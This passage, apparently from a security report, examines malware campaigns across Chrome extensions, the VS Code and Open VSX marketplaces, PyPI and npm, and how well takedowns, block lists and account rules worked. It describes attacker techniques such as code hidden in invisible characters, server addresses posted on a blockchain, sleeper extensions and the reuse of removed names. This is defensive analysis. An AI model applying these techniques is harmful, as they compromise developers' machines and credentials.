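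Attackers can also steal an extension instead of buying it. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* lists the hijacking of 35 Chrome extensions in late 2024 among earlier attacks. The attackers had tricked the developers into giving them access to their accounts. Unlike a sale, the theft left the name on the listing unchanged, so users received the malicious updates from publishers they had good reason to trust.

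Several campaigns in the second half of 2026 reached far more people than QuickLens:

- In July, researchers at the security firm Stripe OLT found spyware in ModHeader, a tool that web developers use for testing, with over 1.6 million downloads for Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser. Google and Microsoft both removed it.
- In August, Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, described 18 Chrome extensions and one for Edge that stole passwords and emptied cryptocurrency wallets.
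- In October, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*, reported a group of extensions with 13.4 million installs that sent people's searches through the operators' own servers to earn money.

The number of users is a poor guide to the number of victims. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) gives a total for the August campaign, but most people with one of those extensions may not have had a cryptocurrency wallet. The number of victims is even less clear for ModHeader. According to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026), its hidden code could record the websites users visited and send the list to an outside server every day, but it was switched off by default.

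The search campaign spread its installs across many extensions, as the fake-app campaign on Google Play did across many apps. Its extensions averaged about 42,000 installs each, so if Google removed ten of them, the operators would keep 97% of their installs.

### What a good record is worth

An attacker who buys an extension gets its users, ratings, age and any badges. Within four months of publication, QuickLens had earned Google's Featured badge, which the store gives to extensions that meet its quality standards. A Featured extension can also be dangerous without being sold. Antipov's *Значок Featured не спас* (2026) reported in June that the store was promoting one that contained a hidden way to run outside code.

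User ratings don't help identify malicious extensions either. Among extensions that had ratings, Hsu and colleagues found a median score, on a scale from one to five, of 5 for harmless extensions and 4.997 for malicious ones. Fake reviews may explain some of the high scores, but more than half of the malicious extensions had no ratings at all, which suggests that few attackers buy them. A simpler explanation is that most users never notice the malicious behavior. They may rate an extension highly because it blocks ads well, without knowing that it also copies their browsing history.

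In August 2026, Google was considering making extension reviews easier to find in Chrome. Vargas (2026), in *Chrome wants more extension reviews, but good ratings won’t keep malware out*, objected that high ratings can hide harm introduced by a later update. Users gave those ratings to earlier versions and, if the extension has been sold, to a previous owner's work. Showing the ratings more prominently would make a well-rated extension more attractive to buyers who intend to add malware.

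A publisher's bad record is more useful to a marketplace than a good one. Hsu and colleagues found that developers with at least one malicious extension had published almost five malicious extensions on average, while developers with at least one harmless extension had published less than one. Attackers have no reason to buy an account with a bad record, and they can escape their own only by moving to another account. Marketplaces could therefore check publishers with a bad record more closely, without checking those with a good record any less.

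Google could also stop a good record from passing to a buyer. It already knows when an extension changes owner, so it could withdraw the badge, hold the first update for a human reviewer and ask existing users whether they want to keep the extension. Honest buyers would lose some users, and a few sales would become less profitable. The rule would also push attackers towards buying the seller's whole account, including the login, which Google would find harder to detect. A similar rule for skills on GitHub would miss cases like the Paperclip clones, which turned harmful without changing owner.

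### Switching off installed copies

Chrome can also act on extensions that remain installed after a takedown. According to Moreno and colleagues, its response depends on the label Google attaches to each takedown. Since version 117, released in 2023, Chrome has automatically disabled extensions labelled as malware. For extensions removed for other reasons, it shows a warning on its extensions page and lets the user decide whether to keep them.

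Google's ability to disable installed extensions is an advantage over skill marketplaces, which can't reach installed copies. If an extension has 50,000 users when Google identifies it as malware, Google can switch it off for nearly all of them without emailing them. Attackers also gain less by coming back, because the old copies no longer work and a new copy has to find users again.

How much this helps depends on the label Google gives an extension. Moreno and colleagues found groups of almost identical new-tab extensions in which Google had labelled some as malware, some as policy violations and some as minor policy violations. They inspected a sample and saw no meaningful difference in behaviour. Chrome could therefore disable one person's copy and only show a warning to someone with a nearly identical extension.

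Disabling an extension also can't recover what it has already taken. Malicious extensions stay in the store for a median of 282 days before removal, which gives most of them plenty of time to copy passwords and browsing histories, and an attacker who has a wallet's secret key no longer needs the extension. Only Chrome does this disabling itself. Brave, Edge and Opera can install extensions from the same store, but their users are protected only if those browsers also check Google's labels.

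After the ModHeader takedown, SC Media warned that people who already had the extension were still at risk and advised companies to find and remove it themselves. Companies wouldn't need to do this in Chrome if Google had labelled ModHeader as malware, but if Google had labelled it a policy violation, the extension would have kept running with a warning.

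## Visual Studio Code marketplaces: the same attackers under new publisher names

Developers add features to Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, by installing extensions such as colour themes, support for more programming languages or AI assistants. Microsoft runs one marketplace for these extensions, and the non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs another called Open VSX. Since October 2025, a campaign called GlassWorm has come back to one or both of them at least six times.

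### Why editor extensions resemble skills

VS Code extensions run on the developer's own computer. *Software Dark Matter* (2026), a study of components missing from software inventories, describes them as having access to local files, source code and stored credentials. According to Datadog Security Labs, they can also run system commands as the current user. A skill gets much the same access through the agent that loads it.

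VS Code has a Restricted Mode, which limits the terminal, extensions and AI agents in projects the user doesn't trust. But *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) points out that a malicious extension can ignore these restrictions and run its code. So the user has to decide whether to trust an extension before installing it, as with a skill.

According to Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions*, a developer who wants to publish signs in with a Microsoft account, creates an access token, and chooses an ID and a display name for the publisher. The steps don't include a fee or an identity document. An extension's full identifier combines the publisher's ID with the extension's name, as in `ahban.shiba`, so the same code gets a new identifier under a new publisher.

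Microsoft reserves its marketplace for the official VS Code. Editors that other companies build from VS Code's source code generally get their extensions from Open VSX, as Pluto Security explained in July 2026. Developers who want to reach users of all these editors upload the same extension to both marketplaces, and attackers can do the same.

### GlassWorm's first month

On 17 October 2025, attackers put malware into seven extensions on Open VSX, and two days later ten extensions were spreading it, according to Truesec's *GlassWorm*. Koi Security, which later audited ClawHub, discovered and named the attack. Its running list of infected extensions grew to 13 on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's marketplace.

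Many of these extensions belonged to ordinary developers. The attackers had obtained the developers' publishing tokens and used them to release malicious updates. They wrote the harmful code in invisible characters, which an editor displays as blank space. The malware collected credentials for GitHub, npm and Open VSX from each infected machine and searched for 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Each stolen Open VSX token let the attackers publish under another publisher's name and reach that publisher's existing users.

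Koi called GlassWorm a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) rejected the label because the malware stole credentials but didn't spread through systems on its own. If a person has to use each stolen token, Eclipse has more time to revoke it. Eclipse also thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of affected users, since bots and the attackers' own promotion had inflated the count.

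Eclipse revoked the affected tokens, removed the extensions it knew about and declared the incident closed on 21 October. Sixteen days later, Koi Security (2025) found three more infected extensions on Open VSX, with a total of about 9,700 downloads. These extensions sent stolen data to the same server as the earlier ones. This is stronger evidence of a returning attacker than there was for ClawHub's TradingView skills, whose publisher had changed the server. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* reported that people could still download all three extensions while they awaited removal.

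The attackers also published the address of their current server on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. If someone shut down the server, the attackers could post a new address for a fraction of a cent, and infected machines would find it. Removing an extension from Open VSX did not affect this channel.

The attackers had left part of their server open, which let Koi retrieve a partial list of victims. The list included dozens of developers and organisations, among them a government body in the Middle East. Koi described the 9,700 downloads as infections, but this probably overstates the number of infections, for the reason Eclipse gave in October.

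### A year of returns

| Reported | Extensions | Marketplace | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14 | 13 on Open VSX, one on Microsoft's | Mostly malicious updates to existing extensions |
| 6 November 2025 | 3 | Open VSX | Malicious updates to existing extensions |
| December 2025 | More than 24 | Both | Imitations of popular tools |
| January 2026 | 4 | Open VSX | One publisher's stolen credentials |
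| March 2026 | Nearly 100 | Open VSX | New malicious extensions |
| April 2026 | 73, six of them active | Open VSX | Clones, mostly harmless at first |
| 2 October 2026 | 2 | Both | Colour themes |

The December extensions posed as Flutter, React, Tailwind and Vue, all popular with developers, according to ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers* (2025). In January the attackers went back to stolen credentials. The Hacker News (2026) lists four extensions from one established publisher, oorzc, and reports that the Open VSX security team suspected a leaked token or other unauthorised access. In October Eclipse had revoked the tokens it knew about, but the malware was built to keep stealing new ones.

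The April extensions were harder to act on. Socket, the company that audits skills for skills.sh, identified 73 extensions as probable sleepers, which attackers publish in a harmless state and activate later. SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX* reported that six had started delivering malware. The other 67 hadn't yet done anything malicious, so a rule that required proof of harm would have left them up. SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Open VSX Extension Clones Linked to GlassWorm Malware* reported that the extensions were also clones of other people's, and that copying gives a marketplace a reason to hold them before attackers activate them.

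GlassWorm's operators have also published extensions that contain no malware but later make the editor install another that does. A scanner that checks each extension separately would find nothing wrong with the one the user chose. Another variant, reported on 10 April, posed as the time-tracking tool WakaTime and tried to infect every code editor on the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Open VSX*. Uninstalling the extension from one editor would then leave the others infected.

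*Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) describes the latest wave, which dates from 2 October 2026 and involved two malicious themes with thousands of installs across both marketplaces. A theme only changes an editor's colours, so a reviewer has good reason to question one that contains a program for loading other code.

It is uncertain whether one group did all of this. The November wave shared a server with the October one, but Socket and others mostly describe the 2026 extensions as "linked" to GlassWorm, and by then anyone could have copied the methods from the published reports. Either way, banning one publisher doesn't stop the next one from using the same technique.

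### Back within about three weeks

A much smaller campaign on Microsoft's marketplace gives a rough idea of how long an attacker took to return. In March 2025 the security company ReversingLabs identified two malicious extensions from a publisher called ahban. Tech Monitor reported that `ahban.cychelloworld` had been available since 27 October 2024 and `ahban.shiba` since 17 February 2025. Both downloaded ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment. This ransomware encrypted only a test folder and gave no payment address, so the attacker was probably still developing it. heise online's *Ransomware test balloon discovered in the Visual Studio Code marketplace* reported downloads in single digits.

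Microsoft removed both extensions. On 24 March, `ahbanC.shiba` appeared, and ReversingLabs found that only the spelling of the identifier had changed. The attacker had last updated the earlier pair in early March, so the new extension appeared at most about three weeks after the removal. ReversingLabs also wrote that the full removal came a few weeks after the attacker reused the name, which is hard to reconcile with its own later tests. If that timing is right, the attacker published the new copy before the old one was gone.

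The copy stayed up much longer than the attacker had been away. The marketplace's statistics suggest that it was available for about 85 days, until about 17 June. Microsoft automatically blocks publisher names easily mistaken for a popular publisher's, but ahban was not popular. If Microsoft had also compared new publishers with banned ones, it could easily have noticed that ahbanC was ahban with one extra letter.

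### Reusing the names of removed extensions

The return of `shiba` puzzled ReversingLabs because Microsoft's rules require every extension name to be unique across all publishers in the marketplace. The company tested this by publishing a simple extension and then trying to publish another with the same name. The marketplace rejected the duplicate from both the original publisher and a different one.

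ReversingLabs then tried the two ways of withdrawing an extension. Unpublishing hides the extension but keeps its statistics, and the marketplace still reserved the name. Removing deletes the extension and its statistics, and either publisher could then take the name. ReversingLabs also published a harmless extension called Solidity-Ethereum, a name malware had used before.

ReversingLabs concluded that the publisher of `ahbanC.shiba` had only unpublished the extension. Under this rule, the name was therefore still reserved, and the attacker could have put the extension back at any time.

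The reused name belongs to a different publisher, so the extension's identifier changes and existing users presumably don't receive the new publisher's code as an update. The danger is to people who search for an extension by name or follow an old recommendation, because a stranger can register the name of a popular extension after it disappears.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Exploit Name Reuse Loophole* found no sign at the time that the company had changed anything. Microsoft's current publishing guide still requires unique names and describes removal as irreversible, but it has no rule against reusing a removed extension's name. PyPI, the Python archive, can block reuse of a malicious package's name, according to The Hacker News (2025).

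### What the defences did

Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) describes most of the company's defences. Microsoft scans each upload with antivirus software and runs it in a sandbox to see what it does. It scans the extension again shortly afterwards, and rescans the whole marketplace from time to time. If the sandbox or a rescan flags an extension, security engineers check it before removing it.

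By June 2025, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. Reviewers therefore confirmed about four in five suspicions, but this doesn't show how much malware the scans missed. Users had reported over 100 extensions in the same period. If those reports are included in the 136, users rather than scanners prompted most of the reviews.

Microsoft gives a verified badge to publishers who prove that they control a web domain and whose extensions and domain have been in good standing for at least six months. A banned attacker therefore has to wait at least that long to get a badge on a new account. But publishers don't need a badge to publish extensions, and someone with a stolen token can publish under the victim's badge. Publishers lose the badge if they change their display name, so someone who buys a verified account has to keep the seller's name to keep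 the badge, which honest buyers may be less willing to do.

Eclipse's main change to Open VSX after October 2025 was to shorten the default lifetime of tokens and give them a recognisable prefix that lets scanners find leaked ones in public code. It also announced automatic scanning at publication. Shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works, but they don't hinder an attacker who uses it the same day. Eclipse could also reject code with long runs of invisible characters, which have almost no legitimate use there.

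The strongest defence is VS Code's block list, which forcibly uninstalls listed extensions, much as Chrome disables malware in the browser. In February 2025 Microsoft used it on Material Theme – Free, a colour theme with nearly four million installs, after outside researchers raised suspicions and Microsoft's own researchers agreed. TechRadar's *VSCode extensions pulled over security risks* quotes Microsoft as saying it had banned the publisher, removed all of their extensions and uninstalled them from every copy of VS Code.

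The theme was not malicious. Its developer, Mattia Astorino, blamed an outdated component that displayed release notes, and complained that Microsoft hadn't contacted him first. Two weeks later Microsoft restored the theme and apologised. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, wrote, "False positives suck, and it hurts when it happens," according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*.

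Human review had not prevented the mistake, because the reviewers treated deliberately hard-to-read code as evidence of malice. Microsoft could have blocked new installations and asked Astorino for an explanation before uninstalling the theme. That delay would have done users considerable harm if the theme had been stealing passwords. A sensible rule might be to uninstall an extension immediately if it is caught sending credentials to an attacker, and to quarantine it briefly if it merely looks suspicious.

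Uninstalling an extension can also leave part of an attack behind. GlassWorm's malware gave attackers remote access to the machine, and deleting only the extension's folder may not remove that access.

In June 2026 Microsoft added a two-hour delay before VS Code automatically installs a new version of an extension, according to The Hacker News' *Visual Studio Code*. The delay gives scanners and researchers a chance to catch a malicious update before it is installed. Two hours might have been enough for the Paperclip attacker's packages on PyPI, which researchers spotted within that time, but it would have done little against GlassWorm's first wave, which was still spreading after two days.

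### When only one marketplace acts

Microsoft's block list protects VS Code users. Suppose marta-dev puts the same password-stealing theme on both marketplaces and only Microsoft finds it. Microsoft bans the account, and VS Code deletes the theme from its users' machines. People with other editors can still install it from Open VSX, and their copies keep running. Until Eclipse removes the theme too, the attacker can carry on without a new account or new code.

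The two GlassWorm themes of October 2026 could have exploited this situation, since both marketplaces had to act before the campaign lost its listings. Eclipse wrote in 2025 that it shares intelligence with other marketplace operators, including Microsoft.

A developer who owns a well-known identifier on Microsoft's marketplace may also have left it unclaimed on Open VSX, where anyone else can register it. Many editors can import a user's VS Code extensions in one click, and the import may then fetch a stranger's extension under the familiar name. Pluto Security identified 150 such names in July 2026.

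In August, Manifold Security found 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX, according to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data*. Fifty-eight sent out fairly limited information, such as the computer's name. The other 19 also collected usernames, details of the developer's projects and identifiers from automated build systems, which could reveal the location of a private repository. Manifold found no theft of passwords or source code. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that all 77 contacted the same domain, so a reviewer who found one could have searched for the rest.

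Open VSX put the counterfeits' identifiers on its list of malicious extensions. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that it later took three of them off, after the developers who had been impersonated showed that they owned the real extensions and wanted to publish them. A block list that records only names is then unreliable, because the same identifier refers to malware in its old versions and to a genuine extension in its new ones. Open VSX has published no general policy for such cases. It could keep a name blocked until its rightful owner claims it, and list the malicious versions separately.

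Some editors also have their own marketplace, including Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code. On 30 October 2026, Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reported the removal of a fake release of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the malicious version gathered information about the computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it from outside. Early reports disagreed about whether Open VSX had carried the same version, and Socket checked the registries' records. Anyone responding to an attack like this has to find out which marketplaces hold the file before they can ask the operators to remove it.

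## PyPI: fast takedown by a very small team

PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the archive from which Python developers install packages with a program called pip. The non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, and anyone with an account can publish there without prior review. PyPI has only one full-time safety employee, yet it deals with most malware reports within hours.

The workload is growing quickly. According to PyPI (2025), developers created more than 130,000 projects (a project is a package with all its versions) that year, or about 360 a day. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 700 to 800 new projects a day for this spring, and Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, gives more than 900. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, describes the staff as one engineer, Mike Fiedler, helped by a handful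 of volunteer administrators and outsiders who report malware. In October the foundation announced it was hiring another security developer, whose duties include removing malware, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026).

Checking 900 new projects for five minutes each would take staff 75 hours a day, and they would still have to check new versions of existing projects. PyPI therefore relies on other people to find malware.

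### From a report to a removal

People used to report malware to PyPI by email. In early 2024, PyPI added a report button to project pages for logged-in users and let trusted security researchers submit reports directly from their own programs. By that summer, 76 people had submitted reports, three of them more than 200 each, according to *Safety & Security Engineer*, Fiedler's review of his first year in that role. Those three probably supplied more than half of all reports, so PyPI would lose much of its detection if they stopped.

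An administrator then decides whether the report is right. In Fiedler's first year, administrators resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours, and over 95% of those took less than a minute of work. Most malicious packages are apparently easy to recognise once someone reports them.

Until August 2024, PyPI administrators' main tool against a reported project was to delete it entirely, which is very hard to undo. PyPI then added quarantine. *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a quarantined project disappears from the index that pip reads, so people can't easily install it. Its owner can't change it, and an administrator can restore it if the report was wrong.

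By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared one. The cleared project contained deliberately hard-to-read code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed the problem after administrators got in touch.

Fiedler also proposed automatic quarantine for nights and weekends. It would take two reports, at least one of them from a trusted researcher. Reports from ordinary users alone would not trigger it, whereas under ClawHub's February rule they could. By March 2026, PyPI had a working automatic system that gave extra weight to trusted reporters.

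If the report is correct, administrators delete the project and often block its name, so nobody can reuse it the way the publisher of `ahbanC.shiba` did on Microsoft's marketplace. They can also disable the publisher's account.

### When the clock starts

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. Administrators handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. This is very good for a team of this size, but these times count from when somebody reports the package, and the malware may have been available for much longer.

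*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a package that stole access keys for Amazon's cloud service and was downloaded 37,100 times between March 2021, when it appeared on PyPI, and November 2024, when researchers discovered it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared release and discovery dates for 861 malicious packages and found that 28% had gone undiscovered for more than two months. Its data predates the report button, and discovery has probably become faster since. Fiedler's chart for 2024 shows the total time that reported malware spent on PyPI falling from months and days to hours and minutes. The chart leaves out nights and weekends, and it can't include malware that nobody has reported.

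If a package goes unnoticed for 60 days, cutting the response time from 24 hours to 4 shortens its exposure by just over 1%, so earlier reports would help far more.

An automatic scanner could supply them if it raised few false alarms. Toda and Mori tested a system of cooperating language models on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. It caught 98.4% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones (0.08%). At that rate, 900 new projects a day would produce fewer than one false alarm a day. The median analysis took 4.5 minutes on one graphics processor, so about three processors could keep up with new projects. But the 500 malicious packages came from a collection of known malware, and the scanner may do worse on malware that everyone has missed, as the Chrome extension detectors did outside the laboratory.

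### LiteLLM by the clock

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package that few people install. In March 2026, attackers instead put malware into LiteLLM, a popular package that lets programs use many different language models, and into the package of the communications company Telnyx. Both projects used the security scanner Trivy in their automated builds, and attackers had compromised Trivy, which exposed tokens for publishing to PyPI. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys as soon as someone installed them.

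PyPI published the timing of both attacks:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

PyPI responded to LiteLLM quickly by its usual standard. Thirteen users reported it, and PyPI quarantined it well within four hours of the first report. But the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads by then, or about 780 a minute. At that rate, they passed 37,100 downloads in about 47 minutes, before anyone had reported them. The earlier Amazon key stealer took more than three and a half years to reach that number.

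The harm from a given delay is therefore roughly proportional to an item's popularity. If a new package with a misspelled name gets ten downloads a day, two and a half hours of exposure leads to about one download. If PyPI had taken four hours from the first report to quarantine LiteLLM, there would have been about 250,000 downloads in total. A marketplace with one person on duty should sort its reports by how often people are installing the item, and an alarm about a very popular item should reach someone even at night.

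As with skill installs, the 119,000 downloads did not all come from separate victims. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, and concludes from this that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version instead of a fixed one. The rest were safe from the new versions. Skill users are probably more exposed, because the programs that install skills commonly update them without asking.

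PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically, but this took 45 minutes longer from the first report than quarantining LiteLLM did. The system may have been waiting for a second credible report. Automation removes the wait for staff, but someone still has to notice the malware.

PyPI advises developers to set a cooldown, which tells the installer to ignore any version published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from both attacks. The two-hour delay that Microsoft later added to VS Code would have cut LiteLLM users' exposure to the last 32 minutes. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reported in July that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, now waits three days by default.

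Cooldowns delay urgent security fixes unless the tool makes an exception for them. They also rely on somebody examining new versions during the wait. Researchers who scan PyPI would still do so, but if every user waited three days, fewer victims would report malicious versions. A cooldown would not have helped against the Paperclip clones on skills.sh, which stayed harmful for about 22 days.

In October, attackers published another version of LiteLLM that stole credentials, according to Toolradar's news list (2026). After the March attack, the project had adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly. This protects against a stolen token, but not against someone who controls the system that builds the releases, and the October attackers had hacked that system.

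### Why PyPI closed its doors for a morning

On 28 March 2024, PyPI stopped accepting new users and new projects for 10 hours and 40 minutes, from 02:16 to 12:56 UTC, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). It did so because of a flood of typosquatted packages, which stole cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and passwords, according to The Hacker News (2024). Security Boulevard's *PyPI malicious package uploads used to target developers* (2024) lists 67 variations on the name "requirements", 38 on "matplotlib" and 36 on "requests".

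PyPI had earlier suspended registrations in May 2023, saying that the volume of malicious users and projects had "outpaced our ability to respond", as quoted in Sophos' *PyPI open source code repository deals with manic malware maelstrom*. It did so again that November and over the New Year holiday.

Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* describes an attacker whom the security company Phylum followed in 2023. He offered about 20 packages of bots and password stealers, and secretly used malware hosted on PyPI to steal from his own users. Whenever PyPI removed that malware, a script created a new account and uploaded an empty package under a random name, usually within an hour. An update then added the malware, and the attacker changed his other packages to point to the new name.

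Faster takedowns would not have stopped the attacker, because each return took him almost no effort. Closing registration stopped him because his script needed a new account every time. The suspensions of May 2023 and March 2024 also blocked new projects from existing accounts, which matters when attackers have spare accounts ready. But a suspension shuts out every honest newcomer, so PyPI can use it only for short periods.

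The attackers returned within three months. On 16 June 2024, they launched a campaign of over 160 projects from newly registered accounts, all with Outlook or Hotmail addresses. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) reports that PyPI already had a CAPTCHA, email verification, limits on how fast accounts could act and a list of banned throwaway email services. Attackers got around these by paying for bot farms that could create accounts at a reputable email provider. PyPI responded by banning new registrations from both Outlook domains.

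PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes another group that prepared its accounts in advance. The first account appeared on 9 June 2025, with two-factor login already set up. Another 46 followed on 11 June and 207 on 24 June, each batch within a few hours. From 26 June to 11 July these accounts published 1,525 projects, 740 of them on 30 June.

The projects contained no code, so this was spam and perhaps a rehearsal for something worse. Limits on new accounts would have made little difference. A one-week waiting period like ClawHub's would have delayed the 24 June batch only until 1 July, and a limit of ten projects a day would have stopped very little, because each account published about six on average. The accounts stood out only as a group, because they shared an email provider and had registered in bursts. PyPI's administrators learned of the campaign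 on 8 July, when a user reported that a language model had recommended installing a project that didn't exist.

Banning a whole email provider is easy to enforce but also blocks its honest customers. The Outlook ban lasted 28 months. In October 2026, PyPI began checking each address's reputation and accepted Outlook and Hotmail addresses again (*Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again*, 2026).

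Attackers still return in waves. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a credential-stealing campaign in which a cluster of accounts published packages in quick succession on PyPI and two other registries. In early December, citing the security company Island, it described a PyPI campaign that had been active since 25 September and had released eight packages in four waves. At an average of two packages a wave, this campaign is too small for a registration freeze.

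### What mandatory two-factor login changed

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes to use two-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password at login, such as a one-time code. By that summer, more than 140,000 users had set it up, including about 80% of those who had logged in that year. Users without it couldn't do anything on PyPI until they set it up. PyPI had about 850,000 accounts, so the rule also stopped attackers from publishing through several hundred thousand old accounts with only a stolen password.

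Fiedler wrote that the 2FA requirement had drastically reduced the risk of malicious code arriving through stolen accounts. That is plausible, although he didn't publish the number of account thefts before and after the change. The requirement does very little against attackers who keep opening new accounts, because they can set up 2FA as easily as anyone else.

2FA also doesn't stop every theft. In July 2025, attackers emailed PyPI users a link to pypj.org, a copy of the PyPI login page. Hopper explains that the fake site passed each one-time code to the real site before the code expired. According to Fiedler's incident report, the attackers got into four accounts and published two malicious versions of the num2words package. A hardware security key would have prevented this, because it responds only to the genuine web address. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had a form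 of 2FA that resists such phishing.

The LiteLLM attackers avoided the login by using a publishing token. With a stolen token, an attacker could also add a malicious file to an old release that people trust. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Nobody was known to have attacked PyPI this way. According to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026), PyPI first checked how disruptive the rule would be and found that only 56 of 15,000 projects had added a file for the latest version of Python more than 14 days after a release.

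### Copies on mirrors

Many organisations run mirrors, copies of PyPI that users can install from instead, often because they are faster to reach. Guo and colleagues searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 packages known to be malicious. Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661 of them (82%), Tencent's had 1,362 (67%), and Alibaba's main mirror had five.

Mirrors copy PyPI at intervals, and some mirroring software doesn't copy deletions, so packages that PyPI removes stay on the mirrors that use it. The gap between Tsinghua and Alibaba suggests that this depends on how each operator sets up its mirror and that a careful operator can avoid it.

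The high percentages probably overstate how much removed malware survives. When a malicious package was already gone from PyPI, the team looked for a copy on the mirrors of Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba and Douban, so packages that no mirror had kept were less likely to get into the sample. More than 1,600 malicious packages were available from a university's server, but 82% is a poor estimate for all the malware that PyPI has ever removed.

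Guo and colleagues also report that 72% of malicious packages persisted for a long time after discovery, but this figure is based on downloads. It is the share of packages, 622 of 861, for which the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from release to discovery. A package discovered after one hour and last downloaded three hours later would count. For 40% of the packages, however, downloads continued for more than two months after discovery, which is a long time for known malware.

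The study dates from 2023, before PyPI had quarantine. Faster takedown on PyPI still doesn't help people who install from a mirror that ignores deletions. Skills have the same problem with GitHub forks and indexes that store their own copies. Guo and colleagues recommend a complete public list of malicious packages, which mirror operators could use to delete their copies.

### Fewer malicious packages in 2025, more in 2026

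The security company ReversingLabs found 1,575 malicious packages on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, a 43% drop, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Over the same period, ReversingLabs' total for all the open-source registries it watches rose 73%, mostly because of npm, the JavaScript registry.

One explanation is that PyPI's rules worked. ReversingLabs had already seen a fall of more than 85% on PyPI from 2023 to 2024. *The 2025 Software Supply Chain Security Report* (ReversingLabs, 2025) attributes much of that decline to mandatory 2FA and closer monitoring, but describes this as speculation. Another explanation is that attackers changed their methods. ReversingLabs (2026) describes a shift from typosquatting towards attacks on the tools and processes that developers use to build software. Attackers may also have moved to npm, which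 ReversingLabs describes as slower to adopt security controls.

A few large campaigns could also account for much of the change. PyPI received about 1,400 reports through its new system in roughly the first half of 2024, and about 1,000 of them concerned two campaigns, in March and June. A year without a malware campaign that large would look much cleaner even if other attackers carried on as before. The big 2025 campaign, from the inbox.ru accounts, contained no malware and presumably wasn't counted.

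The decline has since reversed. In October 2026, Seth Larson, the foundation's security developer in residence, wrote that the amount of malware published on PyPI and removed was up 60% in a year. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) found PyPI and npm malware growing at similar rates between January and May. Mandatory 2FA was in force throughout, so it can't be enough on its own to keep the numbers down. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Larson's figure counts only malware that PyPI removed.

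These figures all count malicious packages, not how many people installed them. LiteLLM barely adds to the 2026 total, but its 119,000 downloads in one morning may well exceed those of hundreds of typosquatted packages combined.

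## npm: confusing names, mass publishing and stolen accounts

npm is the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. GitHub owns it, and with 5.1 million packages in January 2025 it was about eight times the size of PyPI. Installing a package can run its author's code straight away. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), npm automatically runs any installation scripts it finds in a package with the user's full privileges, and the average package relies on 79 packages by other people. Someone who installs one package therefore trusts dozens of publishers they never chose.

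### Names that look alike

In July 2017 a user called HackTask uploaded about 40 packages whose names resembled those of popular ones. One was `crossenv`, which people could mistake for `cross-env`. Its installation script sent the computer's environment variables, which often include access keys, to the attacker. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues, 2019) reports that the attack went unnoticed for 12 days and that, by npm's estimate, around 50 developers installed the packages by mistake.

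The usual way to find such names is to measure edit distance, the number of single characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Turning `crossenv` into `cross-env` takes one inserted hyphen, so the distance is 1.

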